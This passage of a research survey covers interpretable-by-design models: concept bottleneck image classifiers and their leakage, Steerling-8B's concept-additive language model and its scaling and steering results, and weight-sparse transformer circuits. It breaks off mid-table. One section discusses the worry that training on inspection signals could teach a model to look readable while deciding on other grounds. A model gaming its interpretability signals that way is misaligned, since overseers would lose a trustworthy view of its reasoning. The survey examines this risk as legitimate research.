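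Rounding removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.7, but a network can still infer a concept from the species. Saralajew and colleagues found evidence of this on the bird photographs. They trained several classifiers on the concepts that human annotators had marked for each photograph, without the image. The best classifier identified the species correctly in 37.5% of photographs, about half the accuracy of many published concept models on the same data. Only one person labelled each photograph, so the annotations are noisy and 37.5% is a reference point rather than a strict upper limit.

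Much of the extra accuracy comes from how researchers prepare the labels. Following Koh and colleagues, most use majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same 112 labels. A bird standing in tall grass then has a label for its leg colour even though its legs are hidden. These labels agree with what annotators marked in the individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet models predict them with about 95% accuracy. To do so, a model has to recognise the species from other clues and fill in its typical features. Sharing labels across a species also inflates the results of correcting bird concepts by hand, because each species has its own combination of labels and supplying enough of them nearly identifies it.

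Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the photograph could affect each concept score. When the scores came from a ResNet-50, which can use the whole bird, a simple classifier identified the species from them 72% of the time. When each score depended on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, this fell to 43%, close to the accuracy possible with the human annotations. Training the patch-based model jointly on species and concepts raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

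Some designs deliberately let extra information through. Gao and colleagues describe hybrid models with a residual channel, a separate path that gives the last step information that the concepts leave out. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers but show the user only one score per concept. In the bird audit, one such model, trained on labels for individual photographs, was right 67.5% of the time. A classifier given only the visible scores was right 52.2% of the time, so a user could not reconstruct many of the model's predictions from those scores.

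Saralajew and colleagues cite Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need some leakage of extra information to be accurate. A user still has to know where that information is. Leakage scores can help, but can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more each predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. One design, ECBM, scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

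### Concepts for a thousand categories

Paying people to label concepts becomes impractical as the number of categories grows. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) replaced these labels and built what they describe as the first concept bottleneck model for ImageNet. They asked the language model GPT-3 to list the features that matter most for recognising each category, the things people usually see around it, and the broader classes it belongs to. A program removed long phrases, near-duplicates and concepts too similar to a category's name. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, then provided the training signal for each remaining concept.

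The finished model had 4,505 concepts and 71.95% accuracy, compared with 76.13% for the unrestricted ResNet-50. Part of this loss came from making the last step sparse, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per category. An equally sparse last step on the network's unnamed features reached 74.35%, so using named concepts lowered accuracy by another 2.4 points.

A language model can suggest concepts that no photograph could show. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) reports one such suggestion, "loud music". In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) therefore started with features that a trained network already used and named them afterwards. They separated these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each image with a few active features from a large set. GPT-4.1 examined images with and without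 each feature, named it, and labelled up to about 1,000 images as examples. De Santis and colleagues then trained a new concept layer on those labels. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

De Santis and colleagues also counted how many concepts a reader would need to explain at least 95% of a category's score. They compared methods at an average of five concepts, and averaged the accuracy over six limits from 5 to 30:

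| Model on ImageNet | About 5 concepts | Average of six limits |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| De Santis and colleagues | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| Unrestricted ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 76.15% |

With about five concepts to read, the newer method is only four points behind the unrestricted network.

Stronger image networks raise the accuracy further. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.56% on ImageNet with a newer network, Perception Encoder, but gives no unrestricted result for the full data set. On a subset with 100 categories, its best combination reached 96.1%, compared with 96.6% for a classifier that used the same network's features directly. An older concept model, LaBo, from *Language in a Bottle* (2022), had already reached 84.0% on the full set. It used GPT-3 to write 500 sentences for each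 category at a cost of about 20 cents. These models use different image networks, so their ranking does not show which set of concepts is best.

### Random words do almost as well

High accuracy would be good evidence that a model's concepts matter if the model did badly without them. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* by replacing GPT-3's descriptions of birds with random English words. The random words worked as well as the descriptions when the model used 512 concepts, but their accuracy fell sharply when it used 64.

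A small example shows why the number of concepts matters. Suppose a network describes each image with two features, a and b, and a concept layer calculates two meaningless mixtures, u = a + b and v = a − b. The last step can recover a as (u + v) / 2 and b as (u − v) / 2, so it can make any decision that the original features allowed, whatever u and v are called.

Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version. If a network has d features and the concept layer consists of k random mixtures of them, the average squared error in imitating a linear classifier is at most

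E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

where w contains the classifier's weights and λ_max measures how widely the features vary. The limit falls steadily as k rises and reaches zero when k = d. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so a random layer as large as the 4,505 concepts on ImageNet could reproduce its classifier exactly if the last step could use them all. A sparse last step makes this much harder.

Tapli and colleagues obtained over 85% accuracy on the 100-category subset with concepts such as "yeoxs" and terms from Roman law. In many recent models, the concept layer and the last step are both weighted sums, so together they are one weighted sum of the network's features. When Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step before the concepts, accuracy with random words fell by about 25 points to near 60%, still well above the 1% expected from guessing.

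Using few concepts per decision is not a sufficient safeguard either. De Santis and colleagues showed that Srivastava and colleagues' method nearly matched the unrestricted network's accuracy on birds using random words as concepts and only one or two concepts per decision. The method searched for each concept only in photographs of the species it was supposed to describe. A concept with positive labels for only one species effectively identifies that species, whatever the word. When De Santis and colleagues searched for every concept in all the photographs, the advantage of random words largely disappeared.

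When three to five concepts explained a decision, their own method was clearly more accurate with real concepts than with random words. With ten or more, real concepts and random words gave about the same accuracy. The 72.2% result on ImageNet is therefore more informative than the higher average, although they ran the random-word test only on birds.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), shows that a model can classify images accurately even when its concepts are wrong. They studied models that add a concept layer to an already trained network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, several such models barely outperformed random mixtures of the same number of features. They then used drawings of single objects with known shapes, colours and textures, so that they knew the true value of every concept.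 One model, whose concept labels came from an automatic object detector, classified nearly all the drawings correctly. When they replaced its learned last step with the correct rule for combining concepts, accuracy fell to 4%, compared with 3% for guessing.

The detector had trained on natural photographs and made consistent mistakes on the drawings, and the concept layer learned to copy those mistakes. Random mistakes did much less harm. With 25% random errors in otherwise true labels, the correct rule still reached 98%. An imperfect automatic labeller can therefore work, provided its mistakes do not follow a pattern in the images.

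### What a reader can rely on

If the last step is a short weighted sum of concept scores and there is no residual channel, a reader can see exactly how the scores produced the answer. This does not explain how the model computed the scores, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that their concept prediction "remains a black-box".

Even limiting the network to small patches does not guarantee that a concept comes from the right part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues checked where each concept's score peaked in their patch-based model. When all photographs of a species shared the same labels, the peak was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the model often used the head to identify the species and inferred the rest. Training on labels for individual photographs changed these figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts,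 but the peak was still near the correct part for only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts.

They also blurred the part of the bird that each concept described. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a 0-to-1 scale, barely more than blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, and someone reading the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

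This also makes correction by hand less reliable. If the "black wings" score measures something about the head, a birdwatcher who sets it to 0 after looking at the wings gives the last step a false clue about the species. The knee X-rays are a better case, because radiologists labelled the concepts for each image and those concepts define the grade. Even there, good average accuracy does not prove that the model based a particular bone-spur score on a bone spur.

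The list of concepts also limits the model to its task. Five concepts can separate two birds, 112 describe 200 species, and the ImageNet models use thousands. A model using any of these lists could not tell whether a bird is injured or what it is eating unless someone had included suitable concepts and trained a last step for that question.

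## Language models whose outputs are sums of named concepts

A list of 112 bird features is too narrow for a language model, which has to handle any topic a user raises. Researchers have therefore tried much longer lists, in which the concepts add up to a score for every word the model might write rather than for each bird species.

### Backpacks and concept bottlenecks for text

Hewitt and colleagues made the output of a language model a sum of fixed, inspectable parts in *Backpack Language Models* (2023). Every word in a Backpack's vocabulary has several sense vectors, which are learned lists of numbers that capture different aspects of its meaning. To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far, each multiplied by a weight of zero or more. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) writes this as

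o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij C(x_j)_ℓ

where C(x_j)_ℓ is sense ℓ of the j-th word and α_ℓij is its weight. The model then scores each possible next word by how well it matches o_i.

A sense vector is the same in every sentence, so a reader can list the words that one sense of "bank" makes more likely, and the list will hold wherever "bank" appears. Context affects only the weights on the senses. An ordinary transformer, the standard network for language, calculates these weights and is as opaque as any other, so a reader can see which senses the model used but not why it weighted them as it did. A Backpack with 170 million parameters, 124 million of them in that transformer, reached the same loss as an ordinary transformer with 124 million, so the readable sum added 37% to the parameter count without increasing the loss.

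*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CB-LLM, a design that uses named concepts instead of unnamed sense vectors. An earlier method had to query GPT-4 several times about every text, so researchers applied it to only 250 texts from each data set. CB-LLM doesn't need GPT-4 to label the concepts, and it can handle data sets of more than 500,000 texts.

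CB-LLM can also generate text, using an unnamed path alongside the concepts. According to Gao and colleagues, adversarial training removes information about the concepts from this path. Such training typically penalises the model whenever a second network can recover the concepts from the path. The concepts suit only one task at a time. For a collection of news articles, they concern categories such as sport, business and world news. *Concept Layers* (2025) criticises CB-LLM for using task-specific concepts and for relying on an outside language model to propose them.

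### How Steerling-8B scores a word

Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B at the company Guide Labs around a single list of concepts for every task. Most of the model is an ordinary transformer with 32 layers. For each position in a text, it produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers that would normally go straight to the output layer. Steerling first rewrites h as a sum of three parts:

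h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from 33,732 known concepts, which had names before training began. A small network takes h and gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a direction, a learned list of 4,096 numbers, and k̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its concept's activation. The second part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns during training without being given names for them. The residual ε is what remains of h after subtracting k̂ and û.

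The output layer scores a word by multiplying each of the 4,096 numbers by that word's corresponding weight and adding the results. This step is linear, so a word's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the residual.

Suppose the model has to complete "The goalkeeper saved the", and only "penalty" and "day" are plausible. With invented numbers and three active concepts, the scores might be:

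| Source | Activation | Score for "penalty" | Score for "day" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football (known) | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.6 | 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 |
| Figures of speech (known) | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 |
| Concept 512 (unknown) | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 |
| Residual | – | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total | | 4.4 | 4.6 |

The softmax function turns these totals into probabilities of 45% for "penalty" and 55% for "day". If a user switches off only the football concept, the totals become 0.8 and 2.8, and the probability of "day" rises to 88%. Anyone with the table can calculate this without running the model again. In the finished model, up to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to each score, so a full explanation can have 160 terms plus a residual.

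Steerling is a diffusion language model, so it learns by filling in blanks instead of always predicting the next word. It writes in blocks of 64 blanks, and at each step fills in the one it is most confident about. Madsen and colleagues also use blanks to measure how much a word in the prompt affected the output. They compare the word with a blank, which the model has learned to treat as missing information. Most language models are not trained on blanks, so their response to one would be hard to interpret.

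The model can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output. Guide Labs said in its February 2026 release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, that these passages had driven the output. Madsen and colleagues claim only that the passages are similar to the output in the technical report they published in June.

### A list of 33,732 concepts

Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts that covered web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing, so they made one. A language model, Mistral Small, wrote short tags for 44 million passages from 6.6 million documents, producing 14 million different tags. A program sorted these into 80,000 clusters of similar meaning and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral Small named the rest, and after merging near-duplicates the team had 33,732 concepts. Nearly all of these are topics, but about 80 describe tone. About 38% of all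 the concepts belong to science.

A smaller network then labelled the whole training text, about 11 billion passages. Its labels are noisy. A language model rated each labelled concept from 1 (absent from the passage) to 5 (central to it). The network's labels on new passages averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for the concepts in the original sample.

A meaningless cluster can also have a fluent name, so the team asked people to judge the concepts and their names. For 100 concepts, annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in each concept's passages. They wrote their own name for each list and rated how well the words formed a recognisable concept. They recognised a concept in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. In a second round, annotators rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged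 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

These results suggest that Mistral Small names a cluster about as well as a person does. But the second round covered only one concept in a thousand, and it tested the library rather than the trained model, which might learn to use "football" for something else.

### What the training rewards

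Training has to make the model's use of each concept match its name. The loss has four parts:

- The language-modelling loss is the error in filling the blanks from the sum of concepts and residual.
- The concept loss compares the activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the program first calculates the chance that the concept is present at one or more of the blanks. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 86%.
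- The reconstruction loss trains û to match whatever the correctly labelled known concepts leave out of h, so that little remains for the residual.
- The independence loss penalises linear correlation between k̂ and û, so that unknown concepts do not duplicate known ones.

To limit leakage of the kind found in image models, the training program at first replaced the model's own activations with the correct labels, and later did so half the time. In a test on a smaller model, a rating of how well concepts matched their names stalled near 2.6 out of 5 when the program phased out the labels completely during this stage, compared with about 3.7 when it kept using them half the time. Users will not supply labels, so the team phased them out during the final 150 billion word pieces of training to teach Steerling to work without them.

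### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues set five conditions that a model must meet to count as inherently interpretable:

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts, to within a stated error ξ, what happens when someone changes a variable.
3. Validity: such changes are of a kind that the model met in training.
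4. Interpretation: the description of each variable is accurate.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a share ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The additive design guarantees nativeness, and agreement with no error, for changes to the activations at the last step. Training with blanks provides validity for changes to the prompt. Interpretation and coverage are matters of degree and have to be measured. The definition lets the builder choose ζ, and the builder could set it low.

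The fixed list also partly addresses the problem that equally accurate models can produce contradictory explanations. If Guide Labs retrained Steerling, the new model's explanations would use the same known concepts, but could weight them differently for the same prediction.

### What the scaling study found

To test whether making models readable raises their loss more as they grow, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: ordinary left-to-right models, ordinary diffusion models, and versions of both with concepts. They trained each family at four levels of computing power, with four to six model sizes at each level. They then estimated the lowest loss at each level and fitted the curve loss = a × C^α, where C is computing power. With α = −0.060, ten times as much computing power lowers the loss by 13%.

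They also fitted a second formula, which includes a loss that no amount of scaling can remove. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Family | Exponent α | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
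| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that making a model readable reduces its performance by the same small amount at every scale. But taken literally, the exponents imply that the models with concepts improve faster with scale and would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

The researchers do not make that claim, because using the same number of concepts in every model distorts the comparison. The concept layer holds 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling. The smallest models would probably do better with fewer concepts. Their high losses make the improvement with size look steeper than it is and make the fixed penalty hard to measure.

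The study does not measure the penalty for using concepts at Steerling's size either. Training used at most 10^20 arithmetic operations for its ordinary models and about 3 × 10^20 for those with concepts. Steerling's training used 7.6 × 10^22, about 250 times the larger figure. Measuring the penalty directly would require training an ordinary model with the same data and computing power as Steerling.

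Extrapolating from the small models predicted Steerling's loss fairly well. The formula with an irreducible loss predicted 2.61, and the measured loss was 2.72. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities for the correct word piece of about 7.4% and 6.6%. The simple power law predicted 2.25, which was much less accurate. Developers can therefore use small models to plan a larger one of this kind, but an accurate forecast of its loss does not show how much of that loss comes from making the model interpretable.

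### Does a larger model become easier to read?

Madsen and colleagues also tracked four measures of interpretability, which all improved as computing power increased in both families with concepts. Concept loss measures errors in detecting known concepts, and independence loss measures the overlap between known and unknown ones. Concept contribution is the share of a score that comes from concepts instead of the residual. Alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words that a concept promotes match its name.

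The researchers forecast Steerling's results in two ways, first from computing power alone and then from the number of parameters and the amount of training text separately:

| Measure | Better if | Forecast from computing power | Forecast from parameters and text | Steerling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
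| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) explains why the two forecasts differ. For the same computing power, larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping known and unknown ones apart, while models trained on more text had concepts that matched their names better. Computing power alone explained 49% to 75% of the variation among the small models, depending on the measure and the family. Treating the number of parameters and the amount of text separately raised this range to 62% to 94%.

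The forecasts are less certain than the improvement. Guide Labs describes the independence loss as better than predicted. It is better than the forecast based on computing power, but two and a half times as high as the other forecast, whose formula fitted the small models better.

The formulas also differ in how much of the score they leave in the residual as models grow. Under one, concept contribution rises towards 100%, with an interval from 85% to 100%. Under the other, it levels off at about 86%, which would leave about 14% of the average score in the residual however large the model became.

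The concept loss of 0.002 is little evidence of accurate detection, because very few of the 33,732 concepts apply to any one passage, so even a useless detector would have a low loss. If each passage had eight labels, a model that gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0022. Guide Labs reported in February that Steerling detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, which is more informative.

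### Benchmark scores

Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, released by other developers between 2023 and 2025, average between 48.2% and 67.3%. The table also shows results on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The training compute estimates are from Madsen and colleagues.

| Model | Training compute | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven |
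|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 46.4% | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 45.9% | 13.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 48.2% | 17.4% | 49.3% |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 65.9% | 70.3% | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 63.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 64.3% | 46.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 65.4% | 48.7% | 60.0% |

LLaDA is probably the most useful comparison, because it is also a diffusion model and used only about twice as much computing power as Steerling. It scores ten points higher. The concepts may not account for much of this gap, since Steerling's training had other problems. Too much of the text was masked in the second half of the main run, and the MMLU score fell about a quarter from its peak. The training text also contained little mathematics or code. Training on the final 150 billion tokens corrected much of this, raising MMLU from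 29.8% to 46.4% and GSM8K from 14.0% to 44.4%.

Most of the other models' scores come from their developers, who may have tested them under different conditions. OLMo 2, for example, scores 79.8% on a set of science questions, while no other model in the table scores above 53.2%.

Most people use language models that have been trained to follow instructions, and Steerling compares less well after this training. That version averages 33.6% on six benchmarks. Five similar models average between 27.9% and 55.4%, with a mean of 45.4%, so Steerling trails the average competitor by about 12 points, compared with 6 before the training.

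All these models are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. Steerling solved 8.5% of the short programming exercises in the HumanEval benchmark, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 67% in early 2023. The leading models now often finish software projects that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. The scaling results are a reason to think that a much larger model of this kind could be built, but no model near the frontier uses this design yet.

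### The residual and the unnamed concepts

Steerling's concept contribution of 0.876 counts known and unknown concepts together, so it does not show how much of each prediction people can read. It would be the same if nearly all the contribution came from concepts without names. Someone could name an unknown concept after training by looking at the words it promotes, but this would be a post-hoc explanation. The 101,196 unknown concepts are also not very distinct, because the builders saved memory by making each one's direction a mixture of the same 256 directions.

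A small residual can also determine the answer. In the goalkeeper example, the concepts supply 95% of the score for "penalty" and 87% of the score for "day". Without the residual, the scores would be 4.2 and 4.0, and the model would rank "penalty" above "day". The choice depends on the difference between the scores, which can be much smaller than the scores.

Guide Labs first tried to do without a residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a design in which every prediction had to go through known or unknown concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared small models trained with and without the residual. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark on which guessing gives 25%, was about 36% with the residual and 31% without it. Removing the residual therefore eliminated nearly half of the model's gain over guessing, and the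 team decided to keep it.

In February, Guide Labs had reported that removing the residual from the finished Steerling only slightly affected its results on several benchmarks. Both results can be true, because a model may need the residual to learn well and then depend on it much less, particularly after training that randomly switches parts of it off. The February test is encouraging for the concepts as a whole, but it also does not separate known concepts from unknown ones.

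Since the residual ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, the three parts would add up to h even if the concepts had random directions and meaningless names. The finished model therefore gives each word the same score as if h had gone straight to the output layer, and exact additivity doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. Editing a concept changes the output only if the user keeps the residual fixed, because recalculating it would cancel the edit. Gao and colleagues still class models with such a side path as interpretable by design, but say that these models "trade partial structural fidelity" for capability.

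Exactness is therefore not evidence that the concepts matter. That evidence has to come from training, which penalises errors in the concepts and makes the residual unreliable, and from measures such as contribution and alignment.

### Steering by concept

If a direction represents the concept of football, adding it to the model's hidden states should make the model write about football. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 random concepts. They added each concept's direction to the hidden states in the later layers of the transformer and had the model continue a fixed prompt. A language model then rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and, separately, for writing quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either rating is low.

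| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after main training | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt, after main training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main training, steering brought out the concepts more strongly than the prompt did but made the writing worse. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. Madsen and colleagues say this is because the model was never steered this way in training, which means steering did not meet their own validity condition.

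They therefore added four short phases of steering practice to the further training. In these phases, the loss rewarded the model for activating the concept and favouring words typical of it. In a separate comparison of two training runs, the practice raised the combined rating from 1.09 to 1.19 and left benchmark scores almost unchanged.

The directions clearly affect what the model writes, which suggests that they are related to their names. But the finished model's combined rating of 1.15 is no better than the 1.16 an earlier version achieved when the researchers named the concept in the prompt. Steering also goes through several layers of the opaque transformer, so users can't calculate its effect in advance as a simple sum.

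### Does training on labels only make a model look readable?

*Steerling-8B*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the February release, argues that the method is an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to produce reassuring signals while its decisions depend on something else. The post's author worries that Steerling could appear interpretable even if its concepts had no causal effect on its decisions, and asks specialists for their views.

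Exact additivity answers part of this. The concepts have a causal effect on the output, since changing the activation of "football" while keeping the residual fixed changes each word's score by a known amount.

It does not answer the rest of the objection. The named concepts could still have a small effect compared with the unknown concepts and the residual. Their names could also be incomplete or misleading because of leakage.

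The alignment rating is the most direct evidence about whether the concepts' names fit. On the judge's scale, 3 means that many of the words a concept promotes are off topic and 4 means that most of them fit, so Steerling's average of 3.77 is good but leaves room for many poor matches. The average was already 3.73 before the steering practice, when no part of the loss directly linked a concept to its typical words, so training on the test does not explain the score. However, the rating covers only the words a concept promotes. It does not show whether "football" becomes active because the text is about football or because of some other clue, which was a serious problem in the image models.

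Researchers could run similar tests here. They could delete the evidence for a concept from a passage and see whether the concept's activation falls, or train a small model with shuffled labels and see whether its accuracy and concept contribution stay the same. Guide Labs ran the tests described here on its own model, but it has released the weights, so outsiders can try to repeat or extend them.

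### What happens before the sum

Steerling's concept layer comes after the transformer's last layer, and 96% of the model's parameters lie outside it. An explanation can show that "football" added 3.6 to the score for "penalty", but not how the transformer identified football as the sentence's topic.

This matters most when the hard part of a task is working out the answer. Nearly all the named concepts are topics, and a topic can explain why a certain kind of word is likely. If a user asks for 17 × 24, a concept such as "multiplication" could raise the score of every digit, but its name would not explain why the model wrote 408 instead of 418, because the calculation happens in the layers below.

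## Language models built from few connections

Steerling leaves the layers below its concepts uninterpreted. Several research groups are trying to make such layers interpretable, mainly by removing most of the connections inside a model so that a person can follow the few that remain.

### Superposition

Researchers think that ordinary neurons are hard to interpret partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions (the separate numbers in its hidden state). A feature is a property the model represents, such as whether a text is in French. If each feature had its own dimension, a model with 1,024 dimensions could represent only 1,024 features. It can represent more if each feature is a pattern across many dimensions and the patterns overlap slightly.

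Suppose a model has two numbers to represent three features. It stores French as (1, 0), law as (−0.5, 0.87) and sport as (−0.5, −0.87). To test for a feature, it multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's pattern, adds the results and treats anything negative as zero. A text about law gives 1 for law and −0.5 for the other two, so the model detects only law. A French text about law is stored as the sum of the two patterns, (0.5, 0.87), and the model detects both features at half strength. If all three features are present, their patterns cancel out and the model detects nothing. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

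The first number is 1 for French and −0.5 for either law or sport, so on its own it has no single meaning. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

Larger models have room for far more features. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) construct more than a million patterns of 1,024 numbers, no two of which overlap by more than about 6%. They also cite a report of up to 34 million interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

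Researchers usually separate the features post hoc, by training a sparse autoencoder on a finished model, but the autoencoder may find features that the model does not use. Mack and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders fitted to transformers with random weights scored nearly as well on automated interpretability tests as those fitted to trained transformers.

An early attempt to prevent superposition during training made the neurons in a layer compete, so that a few would dominate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the dominant neurons became easier to interpret, but the weak ones still carried many features at once, and a later step in the network amplified them again. Restricting one part of a network may therefore just move superposition elsewhere.

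### Training with one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restricted the connections across the whole network instead. They started from the idea that an ordinary, "dense" model approximates a much larger network with few connections, and tried to train that larger network directly. (This is a different team from Gao, Meng and colleagues, who surveyed interpretable language models.)

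Their models resemble GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and learn from Python code. After each training step, a program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps two of four weights, 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and −0.7 become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A weight at zero can return because the next step still adjusts it, and the program keeps it if it is then among the furthest from zero.

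OpenAI says in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that each neuron should have a few dozen connections instead of thousands. Training begins with all the weights in use, and the program gradually reduces the share it keeps, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. At most points in the network, only a quarter of the activations can differ from zero.

One part of the model is deliberately kept dense, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token (a piece of text) based on the token just before it. The table is easy to understand, and with it the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

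### How a program finds a circuit

A circuit is the small part of a network said to carry out one behaviour. To look for circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, it must continue a "for" loop with "in" and a "while" loop with a colon. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string of text, because Python adds to them in different ways.

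For each task, a program prunes the model to the smallest circuit that can still do it. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, channels inside the attention layers, and the points where a layer reads or writes one number of the hidden state. The edges are the nonzero weights between them. The program deletes a node by fixing its value at its average over the training text.

Each node has a switch, and the program trains all the switches together to minimise the task error plus a penalty for every node it keeps. This penalty resembles the one for size in a sparse rule list. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, which means the circuit gives the right answer a geometric mean probability of 86%.

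Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite test, deleting only the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. The model then did much worse at the task, so by this measure the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough for a person to check each one.

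The first step happens in a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. One neuron is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark, so it detects the start of a string. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign distinguishes the two.

The second step uses an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens. Each earlier token supplies a key and a value, and the current token supplies a query. The head averages the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. In this circuit, the first neuron provides the key and the second provides the value. The query is nearly constant, so the head always gives more weight to an opening mark.

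Suppose the opening quotation mark has a matching score of 4 and nine other tokens have scores of 0. The softmax function gives the opening mark e⁴ / (e⁴ + 9) ≈ 86% of the weight. Suppose also that the opening mark has a value of +1 if it is double and −1 if it is single, and that the other tokens have values of 0. The head then outputs +0.86 for a double mark and −0.86 for a single one. A positive output raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative output raises the score of a closing single mark.

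The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Some of these parts have other uses too. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes keep exactly one meaning across the whole training text. They interpreted three circuits by hand, each of which took a researcher about a day.

### Counting brackets and predicting mistakes

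A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A flat list such as [1, 2] needs one, and a list inside another list needs two. The circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges in its simplest form, and works in three steps:

1. The model marks every opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages these marks over all the tokens so far, and the model treats the average as the depth of nesting.
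3. A second attention head compares the average with a threshold, and calls for two closing brackets if it is higher.

This method is a shortcut, because an average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. With an invented threshold of 0.15, it would give these results:

| Text so far | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Closing brackets | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
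| Short flat list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | One | Yes |
| Short nested list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | Two | Yes |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 15 | 3 | 0.20 | Two | No |
| Long nested list | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | One | No |

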